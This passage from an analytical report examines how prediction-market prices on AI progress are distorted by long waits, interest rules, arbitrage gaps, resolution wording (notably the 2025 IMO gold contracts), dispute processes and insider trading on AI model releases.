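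Other estimates of wash trading are lower. Dubach found a median of 1% per contract and a maximum of 22%, but counted only accounts that traded with themselves or swapped sides within a few minutes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded buyers who dealt with very few partners, which removed only 3.9% of the money. None of these studies gives a rate for AI contracts. Standing offers are a better guide than volume to how firm an AI price is.

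### The cost of a four-year wait

Suppose an AI contract resolves in four years, the true chance of "yes" is 3%, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" contract then has a 97% chance of paying $1, but the dollar arrives in four years. Its value today is

0.97 / 1.04⁴ ≈ 0.83.

A trader who pays more than 83 cents for "no" and holds it until the market resolves would earn less than in a savings account. The price of "yes" can therefore stay at 17 cents, almost six times the true chance, even when traders know it is too high.

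More generally, if q is the true chance, r the interest rate and T the wait in years, correcting the price pays only if "yes" costs

less than q / (1 + r)ᵀ or more than 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)ᵀ.

At 4% interest, prices can drift within these limits:

| Wait | True chance 3% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0¢ to 3.9¢ | 49.5¢ to 50.5¢ |
| 1 year | 2.9¢ to 6.7¢ | 48.1¢ to 51.9¢ |
| 4 years | 2.6¢ to 17.1¢ | 42.7¢ to 57.3¢ |
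| 10 years | 2.0¢ to 34.5¢ | 33.8¢ to 66.2¢ |

For a given wait, the range is equally wide whatever the true chance, but almost all of it lies above the true chance for an unlikely event and below it for a likely one. Long waits can therefore keep prices too close to 50%, which looks just like the favourite–longshot bias even if every trader judges the odds correctly.

The price may be below the top of its range. A "yes" and a "no" together cost $1 and pay $1 in four years, which is worth 85 cents today, so the two buyers lose 15 cents between them. If careful traders refuse to bear any of that loss, the people who are keen to own "yes" bear all of it. A seller may also do better than the formula implies if the price drops early and she can sell her "no" at a profit, but that depends on other traders moving the price.

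The cost of waiting explains less about the prices of short contracts. At 4% interest, a one-month wait can move a price only a third of a cent from the true probability, so it can't account for the high calibration slopes Le found on some contracts a month from closing. It doesn't explain the 19-cent price on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 either. That contract had about eight months to run in April, so if the true chance had been 3%, waiting could have raised the price to only 5.6 cents. A trader who believed the chance was 3% and could buy $2,000 of "no" at 81 cents would have expected a profit of about $400. Either few traders were that sceptical or $400 was not worth the trouble.

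### Interest on open positions

Both large exchanges now pay some customers while they wait for a market to resolve. Kalshi introduced interest of 4.05% a year on cash and open positions, and by December 2026 the rate was 3.50%. To qualify, customers must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250. Kalshi values positions at the last traded price. It can change the rate at any time, so customers can't count on earning 3.50% for four years.

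If the rate did hold, it would solve most of the problem for a trader who could otherwise earn 4% in a savings account. In the example above, she could pay up to 95 cents for "no", which would limit the price of "yes" to about 5 cents instead of 17.

Many traders have better places to put their money, though. If a trader expects 7% a year from shares, she will pay only 83 cents for "no" even with Kalshi's 3.50%, and "yes" can trade at 17 cents again. In December, Kalshi itself offered 7% through a limited programme on money backing perpetual futures, which are bets on the prices of things like bitcoin and gold.

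Polymarket pays 4% a year on the value of positions, "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but only in events that it selects. A list from March 2026 had 13 such events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* still gave the 4% rate in May. Unless Polymarket has added AI events since the March list, a trader who bets against an unlikely AI advance there doesn't receive the 4%, and the 17-cent calculation applies in full.

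### Price gaps between linked contracts

Some pricing errors are visible without knowing the true probability of an event. If "yes" and "no" on the same question cost 95 cents together, anyone can buy both and collect $1. Traders call this arbitrage. A gap that persists suggests that few people are watching or that the profit is too small to be worth the trouble.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues searched 17,218 Polymarket contracts, on all subjects, that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They found at least one such gap in 7,051 of them, and the typical gap was at least 40 cents per dollar. Gaps that large are hard to believe. The researchers used past trades rather than standing offers, and if nobody had traded one side for two and a half hours, they set its price to zero. In a thin market, a "yes" that last sold at 60 cents and a "no"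 that hadn't sold in that time would look like a 40-cent gap, even if nobody was offering "no" for less than 41 cents.

The estimate that traders actually made about $40 million from arbitrage is better evidence. It shows that real price gaps occurred and that traders profited from closing them.

Gaps between separate questions are harder to find. The researchers had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of contracts and events about the 2024 US elections. Automatic checks left 374 pairs that seemed correctly linked, and only 13 of these passed a manual check. The researchers compared only questions on the same subject with the same end date, but AI questions are often linked across dates, such as whether a model will reach a certain score by June and whether it will do so by December.

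Traders may be unable to profit even when the prices in a market add up to more than $1. In the example at the end of the previous section, the prices of 20 companies added up to $1.08. A trader could buy "no" on all 20 for $18.92 and be sure of collecting $19, a return of 0.4%. If the exchange lets her create a set of one "yes" on each company for $1, she could sell the set for $1.08 and make 8%. But that assumes somebody will pay 1 cent for a "yes" on each of the 18 outsiders. If the best offers are half a cent, she gets only 99 cents for the set and loses money.

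The two Manifold markets on when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem had a clearer gap. In July 2025, they gave 55% and 31% for the years up to 2029. A trader could have bet on those years at 31% and against them at 55% for a total of 76 points, and collected 100 if both markets settled the same way. If the payout had come at the end of 2029, the return would have been about 6% a year, little more than a good savings account pays. Buying in quantity would have moved both prices and reduced even that return.

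### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

The evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Schwarz found a link between trading and calibration only in markets lasting at least 90 days, and Manifold's calibration stopped improving once markets had between 10 and 20 traders. Neither result is about AI, and neither shows that extra trading caused the improvement, since big public questions may attract more traders and also be easier to research.

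More trading makes a price harder to move. Dubach cites a study of Polymarket's 2024 presidential market in which the effect of an order of a given size on the price fell roughly tenfold as the market matured. In Dubach's own sample, a contract with twice the volume of another had about a third more available to trade, after adjusting for age, price and subject.

Bartlett's study of Kalshi supports part of Hanson's argument that uninformed bettors help. Makers profit from people who bet too much on "yes", which offsets some of their losses to better-informed traders. They can therefore keep their buy and sell offers fairly close together even where they run a high risk of facing an informed trader.

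Accuracy may depend less on how many people trade than on whether enough of them are trying to make money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found that traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of volume. Kalshi's trading in the presidential race came mostly from Democratic-leaning areas, so prices would have favoured Kamala Harris if people had backed their own side. Prices didn't favour her because most of the money belonged to people who would take either side at the right price. According to the study, such traders can't become large enough to set the price on PredictIt, an older exchange that caps how much each person can invest.

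Thin trading in an AI contract has a similar effect, even without a formal cap. The Olympiad contract had $1,596 of standing offers, so a professional trader had little to win, however wrong the price was.

### Play money and real money

In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money exchange, and three colleagues compared its prices with those of a real-money exchange on 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. This weakens the case that prices are less accurate without profit to attract careful traders. But the games were over within days, so the comparison could not show what happens when traders have to wait years for a result.

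Nobody appears to have published a comparison of play-money and real-money prices on the same AI questions. The nearest case is from early 2025, when Manifold's play-money price for AGI, 14%, was closer to the outcome than the 24% and 27% on the real-money exchanges. But the real-money contracts were on whether OpenAI would announce AGI, which it could do without having built it, so their prices should have been somewhat higher.

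A play-money trader can give up more by waiting than a real-money trader does. She can't put mana in a savings account, but if she is good, she can bet it on other questions. Suppose she expects those bets to grow her balance by 50% a year. By the formula above, a "no" on the 3% event in four years is then worth only 19 points to her, so she has no reason to buy it unless "yes" is trading above 81%.

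Manifold has at times dealt with this by lending traders back part of the mana they had bet on open questions. If the site lent the trader 90% of her stake without interest until the question resolved, she would pay up to 69 points for "no", which would keep "yes" at or below 31%. Loans let good traders correct prices on distant questions and still trade elsewhere. They also let people with bad judgement take bigger positions, because each bet uses up less of their balance.

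In 2024 and 2025, Manifold also ran some questions in a second currency that users could redeem for cash. Cash prizes give traders a stronger reason to be right, but they bring back the usual problem that money tied up in a long bet can't earn a return elsewhere. A forecast on Manifold may therefore depend on the loan and prize rules in force when people traded, so pooling several years of its AI prices mixes different incentives.

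## How the wording of a question decides the result

Two AI contracts with nearly the same title can pay out in opposite ways, because an exchange settles a contract by its resolution criteria, not its title. This happened with contracts on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students in which AI systems reached a gold-medal score.

### One result, opposite payouts

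Contestants at the International Math Olympiad (IMO) have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth 42 points in total. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had taken the exam under those time limits, without tools or internet access (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). The model scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and the IMO's president confirmed it (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025).

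Polymarket had a contract on whether any AI would get a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. It attracted 929 traders and about $1 million of trading, yet "yes" last traded at 0.1 cents. Under the rules, the contract would pay "yes" if the website of either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize showed that an AI had won that challenge or prize, and OpenAI and Google had won neither.

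The IMO Grand Challenge probably had no way to confirm a win. The draft rules on its site require the AI to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and require its developers to release it as open source before the contest starts. The organisers labelled these rules a preliminary proposal and never ran a contest. In November 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called the challenge "basically an inactive idea" in the forum discussion *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute and RexWang, 2024). After Google's announcement, Thaman, Xu and Ad Astra (2025) discussed in *gdm claims gold medal* whether the result qualified. Nobody argued that it did, and Buzzard insisted that the organisers had meant to require both Lean and open source.

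The AIMO Prize was active, but its rules reserve the $5 million Grand Prize for a model that its developers enter in an approved competition and share publicly. OpenAI and Google had kept their systems private.

Kalshi's contract had the headline *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, and according to the summary next to the price, it would pay if an AI won the gold medal. Under the full terms, Kalshi's *IMOAI*, it would pay only if somebody won one of the same two prizes, the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Grand Prize.

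Manifold users wrote many versions of the question. The table includes *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* and *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won*. Where no settlement is on record, the last column gives the outcome the rules imply.

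| Site | What counted as "yes" | Price before the results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Either prize site shows a winner by the end of 2025 | not recorded | No, judging by the last price |
| Kalshi | Somebody wins either prize before 2026 | 30% in spring 2025 | No, by the rules |
| Manifold | Any AI reaches gold on the 2025 problems within human time limits | 70%, later 44% | Yes, by the rules |
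| Manifold | Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano accepts that an AI has done it | 81–85% in early 2025 | not recorded |
| Manifold | An AI wins gold at the Olympiad before the end of 2025 | not recorded | Yes, settled |
| Manifold | An AI open to some of the public before the contest reaches gold | not recorded | No, settled |
| Manifold | A model published before the contest reaches gold | 12% | not recorded |
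| Manifold | XTX Markets announces a winner of the AIMO Grand Prize before 2026 | 52% | No, judging by Polymarket's last price |

AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano publicly disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Yudkowsky noticed early on that the IMO Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source. He complained that a question with this rule could resolve "no" even if an AI was able to win gold, so he made his forecast about ability alone.

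### Two questions or two beliefs?

In spring 2025 a Manifold user pointed out that real-money markets gave AI about a 30% chance of gold while Manifold gave about 70%. Another replied that the real-money contracts were probably about open-source AI. That was roughly right, and it means that one person could have agreed with both prices. If nobody can win a prize without reaching gold,

P(prize) = P(gold) × P(prize, given gold).

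Suppose a trader thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI reaches gold and, if one does, a 43% chance that somebody will share such a model, enter it in an approved competition and win before the deadline. She should then value Kalshi's contract at 0.70 × 0.43 = 30 cents and Manifold's at 70 points, so she can't expect to profit from a 40-point gap between those prices.

But the difference in rules may not explain the whole gap. Manifold's market on the AIMO Grand Prize stood at 52%, and Kalshi's price should have been at least as high, since its contract would also pay if somebody won the Grand Challenge. If all three prices were from the same day, the difference in questions would account for 18 of the 40 points (from 70 to 52), and disagreement between traders on the two sites or trading costs would account for the other 22 (from 52 to 30). This split is rough because the date of the 52%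 price is unknown and only 21 people had traded.

The price on the broader Manifold question also depended on whether anyone would attempt the exam and report the result in time. Manifold later showed 44%. One trader recalled that the odds of gold fell from about 50% to 26% in the last week, as no laboratory had announced an attempt. The drop may have been a reasonable response to the lack of announcements, even if traders hadn't changed their views of what AI could do.

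These differences affect any calibration study. If Kalshi's contract paid "no", its 30% price has a Brier score of 0.09, while Manifold's 44% has a score of 0.31 because its question resolved "yes". Kalshi's traders would then look much better at forecasting AI, but their 30% would score 0.49 against what happened in July. A study of bias would count the Kalshi contract as a case of AI advancing more slowly than traders expected and the Manifold question as a case of AI advancing faster, though both concern the same exam.

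Metaculus has a third version of the question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which was still open after July 2025 with a median date of 15 August 2026. A list quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* shows the median forecast moving from 2043 in July 2021 to 2026 in July 2024, and gives July 2025 as the result. If those forecasts come from the Metaculus question, as seems likely, the list compares forecasts for an open-source AI with the performance of two private ones.

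The rules can also make a question resolve "yes" sooner. In qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), a Metaculus question about the informatics Olympiad, the crowd's median forecast was 28 November 2025. Metaculus resolved it as of 3 February 2025, months before that year's contest, so a result on problems from earlier contests must have been enough. By contrast, Manifold's main question on the 2025 mathematics contest excluded earlier problems.

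### The 2026 contract

In November 2025, after the gold-medal scores, Polymarket opened a similar contract for 2026 that named the same two sources. Traders were nevertheless optimistic. Most of the "yes" purchases that Polymarket recorded in spring 2026 were at prices between 57 and 82 cents, and in June "yes" was trading at 82 cents.

In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AI had done better than in 2025, when 35 points was enough for gold, but the price of a Polymarket contract called "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?" was far below its June level. The price was 57 cents in late July, according to Orrery, but a copy of Polymarket's page from after the perfect scores shows only 15 to 22 cents.

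Traders had probably noticed that a perfect score hadn't settled the contract, and read the rules again. Anyone using the price to forecast AI's score would have been too cautious in June, and would later have concluded that AI had become less likely to reach a level it had already passed. The later, lower price may well have been the better forecast for the prizes, though. The contract runs until 31 December 2026, so a late award could still make it pay "yes".

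The first sentence of the rules also required an AI to get a gold medal. The IMO gives medals only to school students, so no AI could literally meet that requirement. Traders had to guess whether Polymarket's voters would go by the literal medal, the score or the two websites. With only about $10,000 traded in total, few people had reason to spend long on that guess.

### What "best AI model" means

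The rules of the monthly "best AI model" events are much more precise. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* shows how a typical one works:

1. At noon Eastern Time on 31 December, Polymarket checks the text leaderboard at Arena, with style control off.
2. The company whose model has the highest rank wins.
3. If models share the top rank, the one with the higher Arena score wins, using any unrounded decimals in the data behind the table.
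4. If the scores are also identical, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins, so Google would beat xAI.

If Arena's site is down at noon, the contract stays open until the site is back up. If Arena shuts down permanently, Polymarket will use another source, which the rules do not specify.

Style control adjusts the rankings for answer length and formatting. Without it, a company gains from a style that voters like even if its answers are no more correct. Different companies can lead the adjusted and unadjusted tables on the same day, so a study that pools the September 2025 event, which used the adjusted table, with the other months mixes two questions.

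Alphabetical order will rarely matter, since two scores are unlikely to match to the last decimal, but tiny leads matter more. Voters prefer a model with a one-point lead in 50.14% of comparisons, according to the formula for Arena scores given earlier. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 950,000 votes between the two models. The exchange still pays $1 on the leading company's contract and nothing on the other's.

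The contract therefore measures which company's model ranks first in a vote on text answers at one moment. It doesn't measure whether the model can do a day's programming without help, how often it makes things up, or what it costs to run. Better models don't count if they are unreleased or join the leaderboard after that moment.

Settling a contract on what a source shows at a single moment also gives people a reason to influence that source. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a study of about 16,000 Polymarket contracts on the price of bitcoin five minutes ahead. Trading on a large crypto exchange jumped in the final seconds before settlement, and the price then tended to reverse, which suggests some traders were moving it to win their bets. *Mantic Monday* describes a war contract that Polymarket settled using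 a map. A few hours before settlement, somebody changed the map to show, wrongly, that Russia had captured a Ukrainian town, and "yes" bettors were paid.

Neither case involved AI, and votes on Arena are harder to buy in a few seconds than bitcoin. But when two models are a point apart, a few coordinated votes could decide a contract with millions of dollars in it. Settling the contract on an average of the final week's daily rankings would make the result harder to manipulate and less dependent on luck.

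### Questions that never get an answer

Some questions lapse because their subject disappears. The AI Digest survey, for example, asked about OpenAI's persuasion risk category, which OpenAI later dropped. OpenAI raised its ratings in the three remaining categories, which suggests that respondents were too cautious. This evidence is weaker if companies tend to drop the categories that worry them least, because the remaining categories would then show more increases than the full set would have.

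Benchmarks can create the opposite bias. If the people who run a test stop updating its leaderboard once models are close to a perfect score, the market questions that lapse will be those on which AI did best. A tally of the rest will then make progress look slower than it was.

Lapsed questions can make well-calibrated forecasts look too high or too low. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 developments, 60 of which would happen, but 20 of the questions lapse. If 15 of those 20 would have been "yes", the analyst sees 45 yeses out of 80, or 56%, and concludes that the forecasts were slightly too high. If only five would have been "yes", the analyst sees 55 out of 80, or 69%, and concludes that the forecasts were nine points too low.

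In the AI progress tournament on Metaculus, 42 of the 111 questions had not resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The tournament's questions asked for numbers, but if the same share of yes-or-no questions were missing from a calibration study, the overall frequency of "yes" would be very uncertain. If 48 of the 69 resolved questions had come out "yes", the observed frequency would be 70%, but the frequency for all 111 could be anywhere from 43% to 81%, depending on the missing 42. Those limits are extreme cases, but readers can't judge the risk if a study doesn't report how many questions it left out.

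Exchanges and Metaculus also differ in how they handle questions that can't be resolved as intended. Metaculus doesn't score annulled or ambiguous questions, so they drop out of its record. Polymarket's Olympiad contracts, like many others, pay out on "no" unless something triggers a "yes". If the source used to settle a contract is no longer updated, the contract stays in the data as an ordinary "no". An analyst who doesn't read the rules will conclude that traders on exchanges expect too much of AI, although outdated sources explain part of that apparent bias.

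Settlement dates cause a smaller problem. A price "30 days before resolution" may be from less than 30 days before the event, because proposing and disputing a resolution take time. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, avoids this by using the date of the first web report that satisfies the market's rules. The same method would suit AI releases, which usually have a public announcement.

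### Who decides when traders disagree?

The clearest AI dispute was on Manifold, in the market on publicly accessible AI. The creator resolved it "no" on 29 July 2025 because none of the public models had come close to gold in tests by MathArena, which evaluates models on mathematics contests. A trader objected that Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had reached gold by putting an existing model through repeated rounds of checking and correction, and asked for others to have more time to try.

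The creator refused, saying that the researchers had given the model hints and made many attempts. He argued that once solutions are public, people who know them can steer a model towards the right answer, even unintentionally. He offered to pay "yes" bettors double their lost winnings if the same method and models also reached gold or came close in 2026. In the similar market on published models, Manifold users argued about whether a new checking procedure turns an old model into a new system. One user who thought it did admitted having a stake in the result.

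Both sides had a reasonable case, and the written rules didn't settle the dispute. On Manifold, whoever wrote the question usually decides the result, but in this market the decision depended on Yudkowsky and Christiano, who hadn't written the question. One trader worried that either of them might concede the bet "in spirit" while denying that its exact terms had been met. Christiano later clarified, before the contest, that he would count only the 2025 problems, which removed a different ambiguity.

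Kalshi leaves the decision to its staff. Its terms for the Olympiad contract allow it to start a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion", and they exclude any revision that the source makes after the contract expires. *Mantic Monday* describes the effect of a similar approach in a market on the Oscars' television audience. The New York Times published a figure just after the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first, so people who had correctly predicted the final figure lost. The same could happen in an AI market if a company corrected a benchmark score a day late.

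Polymarket International sends a question to a vote of UMA token holders if traders object twice. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found that only 558 (0.4%) of the 140,582 questions Polymarket had listed by October 2025 were disputed, but these had drawn $972 million in trading. About 69% of the disputed questions were about sport, politics or crypto.

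The vote doesn't always produce the right answer. Saguillo and colleagues point out that large UMA holders can sway it, and that the format sometimes allows no right answer. In a market on the 2024 world blitz chess championship, two players were declared winners but only one contract could pay. The alphabetical rule in the AI events prevents this problem. Alexander thinks the process failed in only one of the disputes he lists, over whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal. Holders of "yes" pushed for a vote when Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, saw that voters were already choosing "yes", and changed the recommendation.

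AI systems might help settle disputes. Wen and colleagues asked five language models to decide 259 disputed cases using only information from before the final decision. The best three agreed with UMA's voters 88% to 90% of the time. But the voters may have been wrong in some cases, and models with web access may have seen reports of the outcome despite their instructions.

### What better wording can do

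The Olympiad contracts had avoidable faults. Their writers could have matched the title to the rules, checked that both sources were active, and stated what would happen if one lapsed. They could also have listed separate contracts on whether any AI would reach gold, whether a publicly shared AI would, and whether anyone would win the AIMO Grand Prize. Comparing the prices would then have shown how much of traders' doubt was about AI and how much was about the conditions for a prize.

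Writers of AI questions also need to define the test. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, explained how a team of students that might miss bronze could reliably reach gold if the format changed. The team leader could allow several days per problem, rewrite the questions, give hints, submit only the best of six answers, or withdraw quietly if nobody found a solution. Rules for an AI contest can cover each of these, for example by requiring developers to register a system in advance and report every result.

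Longer rules do not remove all disputes. Alexander reports that Polymarket's staff told him they are too busy clarifying rules to work on the features he suggests, and he doubts that anyone can foresee every case. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed cases and 549 undisputed ones. The best model told the two groups apart with 57% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports rather than from unclear rules. They may be right, but the test shows only that these models couldn't predict disputes from the rules. It also misses contracts like the Olympiad ones, whose rules can mislead readers without anyone filing a dispute.

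Even a well-worded question reveals little if the event it covers is uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that even the clear gold-medal scores revealed little about progress because of that year's mix of problems. On a difficulty scale used by the coach of the US team, five of the six problems rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth rated 50. AI systems solved the five and failed the sixth. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, so the five easier ones were not much of a test. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and every contract on the result could have settled "no" even though the systems were just as capable. A contract on the total score, or on results over several contests, would depend less on one year's problems.

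## What trading by insiders does to prices

A company's staff usually know the release date of its next AI model before the public does, because engineers, lawyers and marketers have to prepare for it. Some traders betting on that date may therefore already know it. Insider trading means betting on confidential information in breach of a duty, usually one owed to an employer. It can make prices more accurate in the last days before a release, but it can also make trading so costly for everyone else that earlier prices become less accurate.

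### Well-timed bets on AI companies

Polymarket International records trades on a public blockchain under pseudonyms, so anyone can spot a well-timed bet but few can tell who made it. The cases in the table come from The Information, Gizmodo and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report.

| Date | Correct bet | Money | Grounds for suspicion |
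|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sam Altman returns to OpenAI after the company removes him | over $16,000 won | A new account made the bet and never traded again |
| October 2025 | OpenAI launches a web browser | $309,486 staked | 13 new accounts bet within 40 hours of the launch |
| November 2025 | Google launches Gemini 3.0 on a particular day | over $150,000 won | Prosecutors say the account belongs to a Google engineer |
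| December 2025 | OpenAI releases a new model by 13 December | over $13,000 won | Four accounts bet in the week before GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th |

Nobody has proved that any of these bets used inside information. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. But new accounts also make large bets that lose. The 13 accounts that backed the browser would look less suspicious if a similar number of new accounts had bet against it, and the reports don't give that number. Bettors could also have acted on public rumours about launches.

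The price at which an insider buys can show how much their information could have added to the public forecast. According to Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business*, one new account bet $40,000 that OpenAI would launch its browser by the end of October and made $7,000. It therefore paid an average of about 85 cents per $1 contract. Either other traders already thought a launch likely, in which case inside information could have added no more than about 15 points to the forecast, or the account's own buying had pushed up the price.

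### Dismissals, charges and new rules

The strongest evidence from an AI company is that OpenAI fired an employee, as Wired reported in late February 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff earlier in the year that the person had used confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't disclose the employee's name or trades, so outsiders can't link the firing to any bet in the table or tell whether the trades involved a model release.

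AlphaRaccoon, the account that won on Gemini 3.0, also got 22 of 23 contracts right in December 2025 on Google's Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he used the account to risk about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million from confidential information. The Gemini launch fell within those dates, but the announcement doesn't mention it. The complaints concern Year in Search data, according to *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nobody appears to have faced charges over a bet on an AI release.

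The CFTC sued Spagnuolo the same day. It wants the court to make him give up the profits and to ban him from trading, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026). In September his lawyers moved to dismiss the criminal charges. They did not outright deny that he had profited from internal information, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which again quotes Wired. They argued that the bets weren't financial instruments under US commodities law, that the US had no authority over a Swiss resident using a foreign exchange, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December. The CFTC has also proposed rules that would write its authority over event contracts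 into regulation (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*).

The case also suggests that many people can count as insiders. Google told Broadband Breakfast that the data came from "a tool available to all employees" (*Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*). People at outside firms can be insiders too. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case against an accounting firm's employee. An AI company's launch partners and outside testers may also know about a model before the public does.

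The two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, used to court people with inside information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, but they have become stricter. In February 2026 Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years, after he traded about $4,000 on MrBeast contracts with near-perfect success (Fortune (2026)). In June Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in 2025 that it was "cool" that the exchange gave people a financial incentive to divulge information, but Polymarket has since added controls against abusive trading.

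Regulators and employers have also tightened their rules. In March 2026 the CFTC told exchanges that they are the front-line regulators of their own contracts. Its new enforcement director said the same month that insider-trading law applies to prediction markets (NYU Law). In November the agency finalised a rule requiring exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The rule may not cover Polymarket International, where traders placed the bets in the table. OpenAI forbids staff to use its secrets on prediction markets. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises other companies to check that their trading policies cover event contracts.

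### The spread that insiders force

Insiders affect prices even when they aren't trading, because market makers have to allow for the possibility that they are. Suppose a contract on a model's release has a 50% chance of paying out, based on public information. One trader in ten is an insider who knows the outcome and takes the winning side. The other nine are equally likely to buy or sell, and the market maker can't tell them from the insider.

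If the model will come out in time, the chance that the next trader buys "yes" is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it won't, the chance is 0.45. A purchase is therefore evidence for "yes":

P(yes, given a purchase) = (0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.55.

A maker who sells "yes" for less than 55 cents, or buys it for more than 45 cents, will lose money on average. Insiders who make up 10% of traders thus force a spread of 10 cents, even with no fees and many competing makers.

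At those prices, each insider gains 45 cents per contract and each of the other traders loses an average of 5 cents. With ten insiders and 90 others, the insiders' total gain of $4.50 equals what the others lose, and the market maker breaks even. If half the others leave because of their losses, insiders make up 18% of the remaining traders and the spread grows to 18 cents, which gives more people a reason to leave.

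For unlikely outcomes, the spread is smaller in cents but larger relative to the price. If the public chance is 10%, the market maker has to charge 12 cents and can pay only 8.3 cents. A buyer without inside information pays 20% more than the contract is worth to him, even though nobody has misjudged the odds.

Dubach found a 2-cent spread between buying and selling prices near 50 cents on Polymarket, mostly in crypto and sport. That would be consistent with an insider share of about 2% if losses to insiders were market makers' only cost. The true share could be higher, because market makers also profit from people who overpay for "yes", as Bartlett found on Kalshi. Nobody appears to have measured the spread on AI release contracts as a launch approaches.

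Real insiders can also trade in larger amounts than other traders. A market maker who offers 1,000 contracts at 55 cents loses $450 if an insider buys them all and the answer is yes. She needs nine ordinary trades of that size to make it back. When she suspects that a launch is close, her safest response is to offer fewer contracts or none, which leaves even fewer offers in an already thin order book.

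### How quickly the price becomes accurate

The same example shows how informed buying moves a price toward the truth. Each purchase multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each sale divides them by the same number. Fifteen more purchases than sales raise the probability from 50% to 95%. If the answer is yes, purchases outnumber sales by ten in every hundred trades, so reaching 95% takes about 150 trades on average.

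If a price takes about 150 trades to reflect what an insider knows, a popular contract on an OpenAI launch might see that many in an hour. A contract with five trades a day would need a month, and the model could be released before then. An insider can speed this up by buying repeatedly, but that also makes her easier to notice.

Other people now look for such purchases. Insider Finder, a monitoring tool made by Tre Upshaw's company Polysights, posted the $40,000 browser bet on X, and followers copied it. The company had 24,000 users by January 2026. About 85% of the trades that Upshaw flagged and posted had won, but that win rate doesn't show that the tool finds insiders. If the flagged contracts cost 85 cents on average, as the browser contract did, people who copied the trades would only have broken even.

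### What this means for calibration studies

Trading by insiders makes late prices look good without improving early ones. In a large hypothetical set of release contracts, half will resolve yes. A month before the deadline, nobody outside the companies knows anything useful, and every contract trades at 50 cents. By the day before the deadline, insiders' trades have moved half of the contracts to 95 cents and the other half to 5 cents. The first group resolves yes 95% of the time and the second group 5% of the time.

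| Prices used | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | Yes | 0.25 |
| A day ahead | Yes | 0.048 |
| Both, with 90% of the weight on the later prices | Yes | 0.068 |

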